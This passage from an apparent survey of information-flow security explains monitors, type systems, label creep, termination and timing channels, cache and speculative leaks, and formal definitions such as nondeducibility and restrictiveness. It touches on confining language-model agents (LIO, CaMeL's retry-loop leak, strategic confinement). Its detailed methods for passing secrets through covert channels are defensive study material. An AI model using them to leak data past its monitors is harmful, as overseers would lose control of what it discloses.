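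Hunt and Sands's system accepts both variants. Fenton's program executes the same instructions as variant A when x is false and as variant B when x is true. A monitor that lets variant A output false and variant B output true must therefore let Fenton's program output the value of x, which leaks it. To be sound, a monitor has to interfere with one of the variants, even though both are harmless. No-sensitive-upgrade halts variant B.

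The result helped Russo and Sabelfeld find an error in a system by Ørbæk that updates labels as a program runs. Volpano and colleagues had criticised Ørbæk's soundness proof in 1996 for assuming that such labels were correct.

A hybrid monitor combines the two methods. When a program branches on a secret, the monitor can scan the branch not taken and raise the label of every variable that branch would have assigned. In Fenton's program, this makes y high, and then z, whatever the value of x, so the monitor blocks the output in both runs. Russo and Sabelfeld proved that such monitors can be sound and still accept more programs than Hunt and Sands's type system. However, the monitor needs the text of the code that the program skips.

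All four programs in the following table are secure. In each, p and low start out public and high starts out secret.

| Program | Type system, fixed labels | Type system, changing labels | No-sensitive-upgrade monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| `if p = 0 then if p ≠ 0 then low := high; output low` | rejects | rejects | allows |
| `high := 0; if high ≠ 0 then low := 1; output low` | rejects | accepts | allows |
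| `low := 0; if high = 1 then low := 1; output 5` | rejects | accepts | halts if high is 1 |
| `low := high - high; output low` | rejects | rejects | blocks the output |

### Why sound checkers reject secure programs

The program `low := high - high` is secure because it always sets `low` to 0. Volpano's type system rejects the assignment because `high - high` reads a high variable and is therefore labeled high. A rule that any variable minus itself is public would allow this program, but `(high + 1) * (high - 1) - high * high`, which is always −1, would need another rule.

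No set of rules can correctly classify every program as secure or insecure. Denning and Denning showed this using Turing's result that no procedure can decide, for every program, whether it eventually stops. A variant of their argument takes any program P that uses neither high nor low and adds `low := high` at the end. The combined program is insecure if P stops, because the assignment then runs, but satisfies noninterference if P runs forever, because the assignment is never reached. A checker that was always right would therefore decide whether P stops, which is impossible in general. So any checker that always answers and never accepts an insecure program must reject some secure ones.

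Rejections become more common as programs grow because of label creep, in which labels rise steadily during a run until nearly all data counts as secret or untrusted. This happens because a join is never lower than the labels that go into it. Suppose an online shop uses a customer's secret credit rating to decide whether to offer payment in instalments. The offer is then secret, and so are the shop's count of offers made, a monthly report that includes the count, and anything the shop decides based on the report. Each label is justified in that the data depends on somebody's credit rating, but the report may reveal almost nothing about any one customer.

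Denning and Denning found a form of the problem in library routines, such as one that sorts a list. If the routine must accept secret lists, the programmer has to declare its input high, and its output must then be high too, so anyone who sorts a public list gets back one labelled secret. Their solution is to let the output's label depend on the inputs of each call, provided that the routine uses no other secrets and changes nothing else. This stops creep caused by how the routine is declared. It does not help with the shop's report, which does depend on secrets. Somebody has to lower the report's label deliberately to publish it.

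### Three practical compromises

*Mostly-Static Decentralized Information Flow Control* (Myers, 1999) laid the groundwork for Jif, a version of Java in which programmers write labels as part of the types. A label names the data's owners and the readers each owner permits. The compiler checks most flows in advance, and the program tests the few labels that are unknown until it runs. Label creep shows up as compiler errors, so programmers must address it before they release the program. They can raise the destination's label, restructure the code, or lower the data's label with its owner's authority.

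Programmers who use Jif have to do a lot of work to annotate their code and rewrite existing Java programs. Jif also lacked the kind of guarantee that Volpano and colleagues had proved for a small language. Zdancewic wrote in 2002 that nobody had yet proved practical languages of this kind secure. His own proofs covered languages with functions, memory and concurrent threads, which were richer than the languages in earlier proofs but still much smaller than Java.

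LIO is a Haskell library that tracks labels at run time. It gives the whole computation one current label instead of labelling every variable. When the program opens a piece of labelled data, the current label rises to the join of its old value and the data's label. From then on, the program may write only to places at or above the current label. This resembles Biba's low-water mark policy, applied to secrecy. Fenton's program cannot leak in LIO. Opening x raises the current label before the program reaches either branch, and the label stays high afterwards, so LIO forbids the final output whichever branches run.

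With LIO, programmers do not have to label every variable or use a new compiler. *Language-Based Agent Control* (Zhou, D'Antoni and Polikarpova, 2026) reused LIO unchanged to restrict programs written by language models. But a single current label makes label creep worse, because reading one secret prevents all later public output, even output unrelated to the secret. LIO therefore lets a program read secrets in a separate sub-computation, which returns its result sealed under a label chosen in advance. The main computation's label rises only if it opens the result.

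LIO would be more flexible if the labels of stored data could change. In *On Dynamic Flow-Sensitive Floating-Label Systems*, Buiras, Stefan and Russo (2014) warn that implementing this naively opens a covert channel that can carry a lot of data. They designed an extension to LIO that allows such changes safely.

Taint tracking drops the program-counter label. The tracker marks data from certain sources as tainted, spreads the mark to anything copied or computed from that data, and raises an alarm if a marked value reaches a forbidden place. Perl's taint mode, for example, refuses to use outside input in a system command until the program has extracted the acceptable part with a pattern. Labels creep much more slowly because branches do not spread them, and the method works on programs written without labels in mind.

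Taint tracking does not guarantee noninterference. It can catch an honest programmer's mistake, such as passing untrusted input to the operating system, but it offers little protection against a programmer who wants to leak data. For example, `if secret = 1 then public := 1 else public := 0` copies a one-bit secret without marking `public` as tainted. A loop around a similar line can copy a secret of any length, one bit at a time, into variables that the tracker still treats as public.

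## Termination, timing and other covert channels

The type systems and monitors of the last section mostly protect against an observer who sees only public results. Real observers can also notice that a program has hung, how long it took, or how much it slowed down the rest of the machine. Every noninterference theorem assumes the observer can see only certain things, and its guarantee doesn't cover leaks through anything else.

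### The customer, the service and the bill

The problem is older than noninterference. *A Note on the Confinement Problem* (Lampson, 1973) considers a customer who gives private data to a service, meaning a program that belongs to somebody else, such as a tax calculator. The service needs the data to do its work, but the customer does not want the service's owner to have it. A miscalculation leaves the customer with a wrong answer as evidence, but there is usually no sign when the calculator passes the customer's income to its owner.

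Lampson called the task of preventing such leaks the confinement problem. He wanted a solution that keeps any program from leaking, even if the program no longer works properly when confined.

This leak is hard to close because the owner has a good reason to receive the bill. Suppose the calculator charges about twenty dollars and can set the cents to any value. There are 100 possibilities, so each bill can carry log₂ 100, or about 6.6, bits of information about the customer. Lampson thought that restricting the form of bills could cut the leak to a few bits or tens of bits, but that eliminating it would take more drastic measures.

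He sorted the paths out of confinement into three kinds:

- **Storage channels** are places that the system maintains, where the service can write and an outside program can read. Files and messages are the obvious ones.
- **Legitimate channels** carry output that the service is supposed to produce, such as the bill.
- **Covert channels** are the unintended paths, such as the service's effect on the load of the system.

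Storage is easy to protect once someone has found all of it, but some of it is in unexpected places. Many systems refuse to open a file for one program while another is writing to it. A program can then signal a bit by opening the file or leaving it closed, as in Tasker's program, except that here a second program receives the bit. Lampson's solution is to give the confined program a private copy of the file whenever someone else wants to write to it, so that the writer cannot tell that anyone was reading it.

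The load channel is noisy because many programs affect a machine's speed, but noise does not close it. If the service has any effect on the speed, codes from information theory can still carry a message reliably, though a smaller effect makes the message take longer.

Lampson's first rule for confinement was total isolation, which forbids a confined program from calling any other program. He dismissed it as impractical because even ordinary input and output involve the supervisor, the part of the operating system that manages the machine. His second rule lets a confined program call others if they are either confined too or trusted not to leak. The supervisor has to be trusted, so its designers must find and block every channel through it. Lampson doubted that any rigorous method could find them all in even a moderately complex system.

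For the legitimate and covert channels, Lampson proposed masking, in which the customer determines what goes into the channel. The customer can work out the bill from published prices, as businesses already do with purchase orders, and the owner can refuse the job if the amount is wrong. To mask the service's effect on system load, the supervisor has to hold the service to a pattern of activity that the customer has specified, which may require slowing it down or adding pointless disk accesses. This may take a lot of computing resources. For customers who can accept some leakage, Lampson suggested a less demanding alternative, which is to bound the capacity of the remaining covert channels.

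### Programs that never finish

Volpano and colleagues' soundness theorem compares the final memories of two runs only if both runs finish. Later authors call this property termination-insensitive noninterference. The following program satisfies it, where `skip` does nothing:

```
while secret = 0 do skip
public := 0
```

Every run that finishes leaves `public` at 0. But the program hangs if the secret is 0, so an observer who notices the hang learns something about the secret.

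The usual defence is that one run leaks at most one bit, namely whether the program finished. Myers made a similar argument in 1999 about programs that run out of memory. The defence is weaker if somebody can run the program repeatedly and ask a different question each time. Garby and colleagues found that an ordinary retry loop allowed this in CaMeL.

Askarov, Hunt and colleagues showed in *Termination-Insensitive Noninterference Leaks More Than Just a Bit* (2008) that a single run can leak more than one bit of a secret if the program produces output along the way. A definition that compares only finished runs doesn't work for such programs, because it would accept one that publishes the secret and then loops forever, and so never finishes. They proposed instead that a deterministic program with a given public input must produce the same sequence of outputs for every secret, except that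 some secrets may cut the sequence short.

This definition rejects the program that publishes its secret, since different secrets give different first outputs. It still accepts a program that publicly counts up from 0 and loops forever once the count reaches the secret, so that the last number to appear is the secret.

Askarov and colleagues wrote versions of this program for three practical checkers that follow Denning and Denning's rules, Jif, FlowCaml and the SPARK Examiner, and all three accepted it. The counting loop depends only on public data, so it may produce public output. The test of the secret has a high condition, but the code inside it assigns and outputs nothing, so checking the program-counter label finds no forbidden flow. The program leaks the secret just as well if it crashes instead of looping forever.

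### How fast the termination channel leaks

Counting up to a secret is a slow way to leak it, and Askarov and colleagues proved that no program satisfying their definition can leak one fundamentally faster. At any point in a run, the program either produces another output, whose value is the same for every secret for which the run gets that far, or goes silent for good. An observer who waits for at most t outputs can therefore distinguish at most t + 1 cases.

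A secret of N bits has 2^N possible values. To identify it with certainty every time, the observer needs at least as many cases as values, so

`t ≥ 2^N − 1`

The second result is about guessing. In each of the t + 1 cases the observer can name one value, and so will be right for at most t + 1 of the 2^N secrets. If all secrets are equally likely, the chance of a correct guess is at most (t + 1)/2^N. A blind guess succeeds with probability 1/2^N, so watching the program adds at most

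`t / 2^N`

In one experiment, a 32-bit number leaked in under six seconds on a 3 GHz processor. A credit-card number with 15 significant digits, roughly 50 bits, would take an estimated eighteen and a half days or so. Each extra bit doubles the time, so a 128-bit encryption key would take on the order of 10²² years at the same rate.

These bounds hold even if the observer can tell for certain when the program has hung. But both are for a deterministic program that runs once, and the guessing bound also requires uniformly distributed secrets. Passwords chosen by people are not uniformly distributed, and a malicious program could try the popular ones first. The exponential growth in the number of outputs needed also doesn't help if the secret is short. A four-digit PIN has 10,000 possible values, so 9,999 outputs are always enough to reveal it.

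Running several threads (parts of a program that run side by side) removes most of the protection. A decade earlier, Volpano and Smith's *Eliminating Covert Flows with Minimum Typings* described a program that asks for a password and starts one thread for each character. Each thread tries the letters in turn, reports each wrong one, and hangs when it reaches the right one. A password of eight lower-case letters has 26⁸ possible values, about 209 billion, but each thread sends at most 25 reports, so at most 200 reports reveal the whole password. Volpano and Smith's earlier type system accepted these threads.

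### Making termination public

The stronger property is termination-sensitive noninterference. *Language-Based Security* (Chong, 2024) defines it for programs without intermediate output. If two runs start with low variables that agree, either both must finish and their low variables must still agree, or both must run forever. The two-line program above fails because it finishes for some secrets and not for others.

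Volpano and Smith enforced a property of this kind with a small change to their type system. A loop's condition may depend only on data with the lowest label, and no loop may appear inside a branch that depends on higher-labelled data. They restricted division in the same way, since dividing by zero can also keep a program from finishing.

The proof treats an `if` much as before, but adds a step for when two runs take different branches. Neither branch can contain a loop or a division, so both are certain to finish.

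Even if two runs that differ only in their secrets either both finish or neither does, a program might hang for one secret and crash for another, and an observer may be able to tell these apart. "Eliminating Covert Flows with Minimum Typings" proves a second theorem, called mutual progress, that rules this out without changing the typing rules.

The cost is that programmers can no longer write many harmless loops. This one always ends, provided that the secret starts as a positive whole number or zero:

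`while secret > 0 do secret := secret - 1`

The rules reject the loop even though it always ends. A more precise checker could prove that some such loops end, but Turing showed that no checker can do this for all of them. Askarov and colleagues think termination-insensitive checkers became popular because they accept more programs, not because anyone preferred the weaker guarantee.

### Three kinds of clock

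A program may always finish and yet take longer for some secrets than for others:

```
if secret = 1 then (long calculation on secret data)
public := 0
```

If the calculation is written out without loops or divisions, this program satisfies the termination-sensitive definition and Volpano and Smith's rules, but an observer with a clock can still read the secret. Timing-sensitive noninterference therefore also requires both runs to take the same time.

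What counts as the same time depends on the clock, and Chong distinguishes three. The first counts the program's computational steps, which is convenient in a proof but far from realistic. The second is external, wall-clock time, which a person outside the machine would measure. It is hard to model because it depends on hardware details. The third is internal time, the order in which threads on the same machine observe events.

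Volpano and Smith could rule out timing differences in their small language by also forbidding every `if` whose condition depends on a secret. The program then executes the same instructions whatever the secrets are. They conceded that this rule might be too restrictive to be practical.

Programmers of cryptographic software do work roughly this way, under the name of constant-time programming. Instead of choosing between two values a and b with an `if`, they calculate both and combine them, with a secret that is 0 or 1:

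`result := secret * a + (1 - secret) * b`

The program now always does the work of both branches. This is tolerable for encryption, where the loops are short and their lengths are public, but it is much harder to write a web browser this way. The alternative is padding, which holds back each result until a fixed time has passed. Padding is a form of Lampson's masking, and it makes every run as slow as the slowest one the designer wants to hide. The fixed timetable in the seL4 proof is similar. It stops a partition from signalling through the length of its turn, but a partition with nothing to do still uses up its turn.

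### Equal probabilities

Internal time matters even to an observer who has no clock. Consider a program with two threads, one on each line:

```
if secret = 1 then (eight extra steps); public := 1
public := 0
```

Suppose testing the condition takes one step, as does each assignment. While both threads have steps left, the scheduler tosses a fair coin before each step to decide which thread runs next. `public` ends at 0 only if the first thread finishes all its steps before the second takes its only one.

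| | Secret is 0 | Secret is 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Steps in the first thread | 2 | 10 |
| Chance that `public` ends at 0 | 1/4 | 1/1,024 |
| Chance that `public` ends at 1 | 3/4 | 1,023/1,024 |

Both final values are possible whatever the secret is, so this program would pass a test that checks only which results can occur. But a final 0 is 256 times as likely if the secret is 0 as if it is 1, so an observer who sees a final 0 can be fairly confident that the secret is 0.

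Probabilistic noninterference closes this gap. It requires that, for any two starting memories that agree on the low variables, each result the observer might see has the same probability from both. Results may vary from run to run, but the secret must not affect how often each occurs. Language models sample their words at random, so Garby and colleagues' theorem for agents is also probabilistic, though it remains termination-insensitive.

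Volpano and Smith, in *Probabilistic Noninterference in a Concurrent Language*, found that programs accepted by their earlier type system for threads could leak in this way once the scheduler made random choices. They fixed this without making the types stricter, by requiring the scheduler to run any command that tests a secret, along with everything inside it, as one indivisible step. In the example, the first thread then takes two steps for either value of the secret, and `public` ends at 0 with probability 1/4 in both cases.

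Other threads must wait while the indivisible command runs, and the command helps only against observers inside the machine. A person with a stopwatch can still see that the program takes longer when the secret is 1. The probabilities in such a proof also depend on the scheduler, so a guarantee for one that picks threads uniformly at random may fail under a different scheduler.

### What the processor does behind the program's back

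All these definitions describe a program by the steps in its text. Processors also do things that are not in the text, and some of these depend on secrets.

The oldest trouble comes from caches. A cache is a small, fast memory that keeps copies of recently used data, so a second access to the same data is quicker than the first. Consider

`x := table[secret]`

A table lookup indexed by a secret has no branches or loops and takes the same number of steps for every secret, but which part of the table it loads into the cache depends on the secret. Another program that shares the cache can time its own memory accesses to estimate which part was loaded. Constant-time programming therefore also forbids memory addresses that depend on secrets. To look up one entry by a secret index, a program may have to read the whole table every time.

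Chong's lecture slides also list heat, noise and power consumption as channels, and describe a side channel as a covert channel that a passive adversary observes. Lampson worried about a service that leaks deliberately, but with side channels the program that holds the secret need not be malicious. An honest encryption routine, for example, can leave traces in a cache.

Speculative execution is a worse problem for proofs. When a processor reaches a branch whose condition has not yet been computed, it predicts the outcome and runs ahead. If the prediction is wrong, the processor discards the results and takes the other branch. The program's variables end up correct, but the cache may still hold traces of the data that the abandoned instructions touched. In January 2018 researchers disclosed Spectre, a family of attacks that exploit these traces.

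A source-level proof about `if allowed then read(secret)` assumes that nothing is read when `allowed` is false, but a speculating processor may briefly do the read anyway. Compilers may also turn carefully written branch-free code back into a branch. The proofs are still correct, but they describe a simpler machine than the one people use.

One response is to write down what a processor is allowed to reveal and then prove things about that. Guarnieri, Köpf and colleagues worked this out in *Hardware-Software Contracts for Secure Speculation* (2021). A contract assigns to every run of a program a list of observations, such as the instructions it executes and the memory addresses it uses. Depending on the contract, the list may include what happens on wrongly guessed paths. There are then two things to prove:

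- **Hardware:** if two runs have the same list, an attacker who watches the real processor's caches and timing cannot tell them apart.
- **Software:** two runs of the program that differ only in their secrets have the same list.

Together these imply that the attacker learns nothing about the secrets. Verifiers can do the software proof without modeling caches and the hardware proof without considering any particular program.

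Either the processor or the programmer still has to prevent leaks from wrongly guessed paths. If the contract leaves these paths out, programmers can reason about their code in the ordinary way, but the processor has to restrict its guessing and will probably be slower. If the contract includes them, the processor can guess freely, but programmers must make sure their code is safe even on paths it should never take.

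In 2023 Wang, Mohr and colleagues checked the designs of some open-source processors against contracts of this kind. The method needs the full design, which the makers of most commercial processors keep secret. A contract also covers only the attacker it describes, so one written for an observer on the same machine does not protect against somebody measuring the power supply.

### How slow is slow enough?

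The US Department of Defense followed Lampson's advice to bound the channels that cannot be removed. In the 1980s it published criteria for evaluating secure computer systems, known as the Orange Book. The book's chapter *A Guideline on Covert Channels* classifies channels differently from Lampson. A covert storage channel lets one process write to a storage location, directly or indirectly, and another read it, which would include Lampson's trick with open files. A covert timing channel lets one process affect how quickly the system responds to another.

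The guideline gives three rates:

| Rate | Guideline | Time to leak a 256-bit key |
|---|---|---|
| Above 100 bits per second | Too high for a system to count as secure | less than 2.56 seconds |
| Below 1 bit per second | Acceptable "in most application environments" | more than 4 minutes 16 seconds |
| Above 1 bit in 10 seconds | The system should be able to audit use of the channel, where possible | less than 42 minutes 40 seconds |

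The times come from simple division and assume that the channel carries useful bits without error. The first threshold was set at 100 bits per second because that was about the speed of many computer terminals at the time. The second was a compromise because, according to the guideline, slow channels were often deeply built into a system, and slowing them further tends to slow the system for legitimate users.

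Auditing was meant to help with channels that designers could not get below one bit per second without ruining performance, because administrators could watch for their use and respond. The National Computer Security Center's *A Guide to Understanding Covert Channel Analysis of Trusted Systems* later gave manufacturers and evaluators more detailed advice on meeting the requirements.

These rules were chiefly a response to the threat of Trojan horses. *Architectural Implications of Covert Channels* points out that a program planted by someone with a low clearance needs a covert channel to get at high data, while a disloyal user with a high clearance does not. The channel is typically a side effect of trusted software working as it should.

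Limiting a covert channel to one bit per second makes it hard to steal a large archive, because the channel can carry only 86,400 bits a day, or about 11 kilobytes, which is a few pages of text. The limit offers almost no protection for a 256-bit key, which would leak in under five minutes, and everything encrypted with it may then be readable. The channel would have to be slower than about one bit every 34 hours for the key to last a year.

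A single rate can also be misleading. Askarov and colleagues' counting program leaked 32 bits in under six seconds, more than five bits per second and well above the acceptable limit. By their estimate for the card number, the same channel averages about one bit every nine hours, and it is useless for leaking a key. Doubling the length of a key doubles the time needed to leak it through an ordinary channel that carries one bit per second, but squares the time needed through the termination channel. Judging whether a leak is tolerable therefore requires knowing the length of the secret and how the channel works, as well as its speed on some benchmark.

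A correct bound on the number of bits that leak does not determine which bits leak. In *A Note on the Strategic Confinement Problem*, Schroeder de Witt (2026) argues that a sender able to choose the bits can do great harm with very few.

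## Nondeterministic systems and possibilistic security properties

Goguen and Meseguer's definition requires Low's output to stay the same when High's actions are deleted from a run. This makes sense only if each sequence of actions has one possible output. Suppose a machine ignores High and shows Low a random bit whenever Low looks at it. Low may see 0 in a run where High acts and 1 when the run is repeated without High's actions. The outputs differ, although High had no influence on either.

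Many real systems are nondeterministic. O'Neill, Clarkson and Chong, in *Information-Flow Security for Interactive Programs*, distinguish choices that a program makes at random from choices that its designers leave open, such as the order in which a scheduler runs threads. In both cases the same inputs can produce different outputs, so a definition of security has to compare the possible outcomes.

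From the mid-1980s, researchers proposed a series of definitions of security that treat a system as the set of all traces it can produce. Low's view of a trace consists of Low's own inputs and outputs, and likewise for High. The definitions are possibilistic, meaning that they consider which traces are possible but not how probable they are. They differ in which possibilities Low must be unable to rule out.

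### Nondeducibility

Sutherland proposed nondeducibility in 1986. A system satisfies it if, for every sequence of high inputs and every possible view for Low, some run of the system has both. Low therefore cannot rule out any sequence of high inputs from what it sees.

Unlike noninterference, nondeducibility permits encryption. In an example from Purdue University, one high user writes a message, another supplies a string of random bits, and Low sees the XOR of the message and the string, which is 1 wherever their bits differ and 0 wherever they match. Given the right random string, any message could have produced any output, so nondeducibility holds. Noninterference fails because Low would see something different if the high users had done nothing.

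Like every possibilistic definition, nondeducibility ignores how likely each result is. Chong gives an example program that publishes either a secret number or a random one from the same range. The program satisfies nondeducibility even if a fair coin decides between the two, in which case the published number equals the secret more than half the time.

In *Security Models and Information Flow*, McLean objected instead that nondeducibility cannot distinguish a flow from High to Low from a flow in the other direction. Nondeducibility requires every high input sequence to be compatible with every low view, and compatibility is symmetric. If a low view rules out a high input sequence, that sequence also rules out that view. McLean concluded that nondeducibility measures shared information, which suits compartments that must stay apart but not security levels, where information may flow upward.

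McLean illustrated this with a system that hands out unique identifiers. Low picks a number, the system shows it to High, and High must pick a different one. Information moves only from Low to High, yet nondeducibility fails because no run has both users picking the same number. Limiting a theory of security to systems that accept every input at any time would avoid the problem, but he did not think a definition of information flow should force that limit.

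His own proposal brings in time. What Low has now may depend on Low's past, but High's past must not add anything to the prediction:

`P(low now | high past, low past) = P(low now | low past)`

Even when one event precedes and predicts another, it may not cause it. McLean describes a system that copies each low value into a high audit file before writing it to the low file, so that a crash cannot erase the record. The high file therefore predicts what the low file will contain, although a low user's action causes both. He concluded that a real breach requires both a statistical and a causal dependency. His formula might handle this example, since Low's earlier data may already reveal what is about to appear, but he did not claim that it would handle more elaborate cases.

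### Recombining traces

Later definitions require that altering or combining a system's possible traces in a specified way yields a possible trace.

Generalized noninterference, which McCullough introduced in 1987, requires that if high inputs are inserted into or deleted from any trace at any point, the system also has a trace with the altered high inputs and the same low events. Apart from the altered inputs, the two traces may differ only in their high outputs.

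Generalized noninterference is stricter than nondeducibility, which only requires that the high inputs fit somewhere among the low events. *A Comparison of Semantic Models for Noninterference* (van der Meyden and Zhang, 2008) illustrates the difference with a small machine. The first time Low looks, the machine shows 0 or 1, and every later look shows the same bit. If High presses a button before Low's first look, the bit is always 0. If Low sees a 1, High may still have pressed the button any number of times after the first look, so nondeducibility holds. Generalized noninterference fails because no trace has a press followed by a first look that shows 1, so Low can tell that High did not press the button before then.

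Generalized noninterference protects only high users' inputs. McLean considers a system that turns a low user's number into a secret encryption key for a high user. The system would still satisfy the definition if it also copied every key to a low channel, because it has no high inputs. He proposes counting the key-generating program itself as a high input.

O'Halloran introduced noninference, which requires that deleting all high events, both inputs and outputs, from any possible trace leaves a possible trace. Low can then never be certain that High did anything. Zakinthinos and Lee (1997), in *A General Theory of Security Properties*, point out that this is too strict for a system that only keeps a journal of low events on a high device. Low learns nothing about High from the journal, but deleting the entries while keeping the events they record leaves an impossible trace. Noninference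 is also too lenient, because it accepts the button machine, where deleting High's presses from any trace leaves a possible trace. McLean, in *A General Theory of Composition for Trace Sets*, defined a weaker version, generalized noninference, which deletes the high inputs but lets the high outputs change. It accepts the journal but also still accepts the button machine.

McLean also defined separability, which requires every low view to be compatible with every high view, including High's outputs, however their events interleave. Zakinthinos and Lee compare a separable system to two separate systems, one for High and one for Low. The journal does not satisfy separability because its entries depend on what Low does. McLean called separability close to ideal for nondeterministic systems, but limited to those in which low events cannot affect high ones.

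Zakinthinos and Lee tried to remove that limit with what they called the perfect security property. It has two parts:

- Deleting all high events from a trace must leave a possible trace, as in noninference.
- If a high event could happen at some point in a trace, and no other high events follow that point, inserting the event there must leave the later low events possible.

The second part depends on everything that has happened so far, so Low's actions may determine which high events can come next. Zakinthinos and Lee argue that their property is the weakest that stops all flow from High to Low, but their own journal example casts doubt on this. They consider the journal secure, yet they say it fails noninference, so it must also fail the first part of their property. The journal passes only if entries can lag behind the events they record.

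### Restrictiveness and the order of strength

McCullough himself came to prefer another property, restrictiveness, because connecting systems that satisfy generalized noninterference can produce one that does not. Van der Meyden and Zhang restate restrictiveness as a form of unwinding. A machine is restrictive if somebody can group its states by what they look like to Low so that two conditions hold:

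- **High actions:** a high action always leads to a state in the same group.
- **Low actions:** if s and t are in the same group, and a low action in s can give output o and lead to s′, then the same action in t can also give output o and lead to some t′ in the same group as s′.

The conditions resemble those for deterministic machines, except that the output and next state only have to be possible. They imply generalized noninterference because inserting or deleting a high action keeps the machine in the same group of states, so every later low event remains possible.

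The reverse does not hold, because restrictiveness also depends on when the machine makes its choices. Consider a machine on which Low's first look returns "ready" and every later look returns a bit. The machine tosses a coin for the bit at the first look, or at the second if High acted before the first. Low sees "ready" and then 0 or "ready" and then 1, whatever High does, so generalized noninterference holds. But after the first look, the bit is already fixed if High had not acted, and still undecided if High had. The low-action condition would put the undecided state in the same group as both the state fixed at 0 and the state fixed at 1. Those two give different outputs, so no suitable grouping exists.

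The table compares the properties for machines that accept every action at any time, give High and Low no shared clock, and allow a run in which nobody acts. For such machines, generalized noninference is equivalent to nondeducibility. If a low view is possible when High does nothing, it is also possible when High acts only after Low has finished.

| Stronger property | Weaker property | Machine with only the weaker one |
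|---|---|---|
| Separability | Generalized noninterference | Journal |
| Separability | Noninference | Button machine |
| Restrictiveness | Generalized noninterference | Late coin toss |
| Generalized noninterference | Nondeducibility | Button machine |
| Noninference | Nondeducibility | Journal |

The order is only partial. The journal satisfies generalized noninterference but not noninference, and the button machine satisfies noninference but not generalized noninterference. Separability and restrictiveness are not comparable in this form either, since the journal is restrictive but not separable, and the late coin toss is separable but not restrictive.

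On deterministic machines, van der Meyden and Zhang proved that nondeducibility and restrictiveness both coincide with Goguen and Meseguer's noninterference. Generalized noninterference lies between the two in strength, so it also coincides with noninterference on these machines.

### A leak through High's reactions

Wittbold and Johnson (1990), in *Information Flow in Nondeterministic Systems*, found a leak that does not show up in High's inputs at all. Their machine works in rounds:

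1. The machine picks a random bit y and shows it to High.
2. High enters a bit x.
3. Low sees x XOR y.

If Low sees 0, then x and y were equal, and if Low sees 1, they differed. Either value of x is possible in both cases, so every low output is compatible with every high input, and nondeducibility holds.

But High sees y before choosing x. To send a message bit m, High enters m XOR y. Low then sees m XOR y XOR y, which is m, because XORing with the same bit twice changes nothing. Four rounds might go like this:

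| | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Message bit m | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Random bit y, shown to High | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| High enters m XOR y | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Low sees | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Low receives the whole message without error but learns nothing about what High entered. A definition that protects only the inputs would still miss this leak if it took probabilities into account, because when y is a fair coin toss, x is equally likely to be 0 or 1 whatever Low sees. As O'Neill and colleagues put it, the program never acquires the message, which is neither an input nor the starting value of a variable. The machine resembles the encryption system from the Purdue slides, except that the sender sees the random bits in advance and can cancel them out.

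Generalized noninterference can also miss the leak, depending on the version. McCullough's original version lets high outputs change only after the point where the high inputs change. The machine fails this version because y appears before x and so must stay fixed when x changes. McLean dropped this condition to simplify the definition, after finding that it didn't affect his results about connecting systems. Without the condition, y can change to match x, so the machine passes.

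Wittbold and Johnson's repair was nondeducibility on strategies. A strategy is a rule that chooses High's next input from everything High has seen and entered so far. The system is secure if the set of views that Low might have is the same for every high strategy. In one round of the XOR machine, the sets differ:

| High's strategy | What Low might see |
|---|---|
| Always enter 0 | 0 or 1 |
| Enter y | 0 |
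| Enter the opposite of y | 1 |

The earlier definitions treat High's behaviour as a list of inputs fixed in advance. No such list can carry a message through this machine, because the random bits would scramble it. A definition of security must therefore cover how a party reacts to what it sees, as well as what it enters.

Clark and Hunt, in *Non-Interference for Deterministic Interactive Programs*, showed that noninterference for deterministic programs can be defined without strategies. Once Low's behaviour is fixed, a given high strategy always leads to the same inputs in such a program, so High could have entered them without looking at any output.

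Van der Meyden and Zhang proved that nondeducibility on strategies also coincides with ordinary nondeducibility in systems without a shared clock, but for a less reassuring reason. The system can delay High's actions for any length of time, so every strategy allows runs in which High acts too late to affect Low. The definition therefore still accepts the button machine, even though Low can learn from a 1 that High did not press the button in time.

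*The Complexity of Synchronous Notions of Information Flow Security* (Cassez, van der Meyden and Zhang, 2014) formulates nondeducibility on inputs, nondeducibility on strategies and an unwinding-based property for systems in which everyone knows the time, so that the definitions also cover timing attacks. It proves that all three properties are decidable for finite-state systems. For programs, O'Neill and colleagues adapted Volpano's type system to enforce a strategy-based definition.

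### Building the definitions from common parts

With so many definitions, researchers looked for a common form. McLean observed that these properties must be requirements on sets of traces, not on individual traces. A system that can produce every trace satisfies them all. Removing traces until Low always sees a copy of High's input leaves a system that violates them, even though the original system could also produce every remaining trace.

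He expressed them with selective interleaving functions, which take two traces and build a third from their parts. A system satisfies a property if, for any two of its traces, some function of the right type gives another of its traces. The type specifies where each part of the new trace comes from:

| Property | High inputs | Low inputs | High outputs | Low outputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separability | first trace | second trace | first trace | second trace |
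| Generalized noninterference | first trace | second trace | anything | second trace |

Noninference has the same type as separability, but the first trace must be the one in which nobody does anything. Generalized noninference restricts generalized noninterference in the same way. Much of the order of strength follows directly from these definitions. For example, a trace that meets separability's requirements also meets those of generalized noninterference, which differ only in leaving one entry free.

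Each of the four parts can come from the first trace, the second, or neither, so there are 3⁴ = 81 types. In *Expressing Security Properties Using Selective Interleaving Functions*, Halpern and Petride (2018) proved that none of these types expresses nondeducibility on strategies. That property depends on which strategy produced a trace, but the types only specify which inputs and outputs to copy.

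Halpern and Petride also found that the types cannot always express two requirements at once. One type expresses generalized noninterference and another expresses its reverse, which protects Low's inputs from High, but no type expresses both. The two requirements together also do not imply separability. In their counterexample, each trace forever repeats one combination of four bits, which are High's input and output and Low's input and output. The system allows all 16 combinations except the one in which High's bits are both 1 and Low's are both 0. Generalized noninterference holds in both directions, because changing either user's output turns the forbidden combination into an allowed one. Separability fails, because when Low enters and sees 0, Low can rule out that High entered and saw 1.

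Allowing arbitrary sets of functions, rather than only the 81 types, removes these limits. Under mild conditions, such sets can express every security property. Halpern and Petride see little value in this result, because constructing the functions requires already knowing which systems satisfy the property.

Mantel's *Possibilistic Definitions of Security* (2000) instead provides a kit of small requirements, called basic security predicates, and builds generalized noninterference, separability and other properties by combining them. Mantel and Sabelfeld (2002), in *A Unifying Approach to the Security of Distributed and Multi-Threaded Programs*, explain how it works. The designer first sorts all events into three groups: those the observer can see, those that are confidential, and those that are neither. The predicates then specify which changes to the confidential events must be possible.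 Two of them are:

- **Deletion:** removing the last confidential event from a trace must leave the visible events after it possible. The observer then cannot deduce that the event happened.
- **Insertion:** adding any confidential event at a point with no later confidential events must also leave the later visible events possible. The observer then cannot deduce that the event did not happen.

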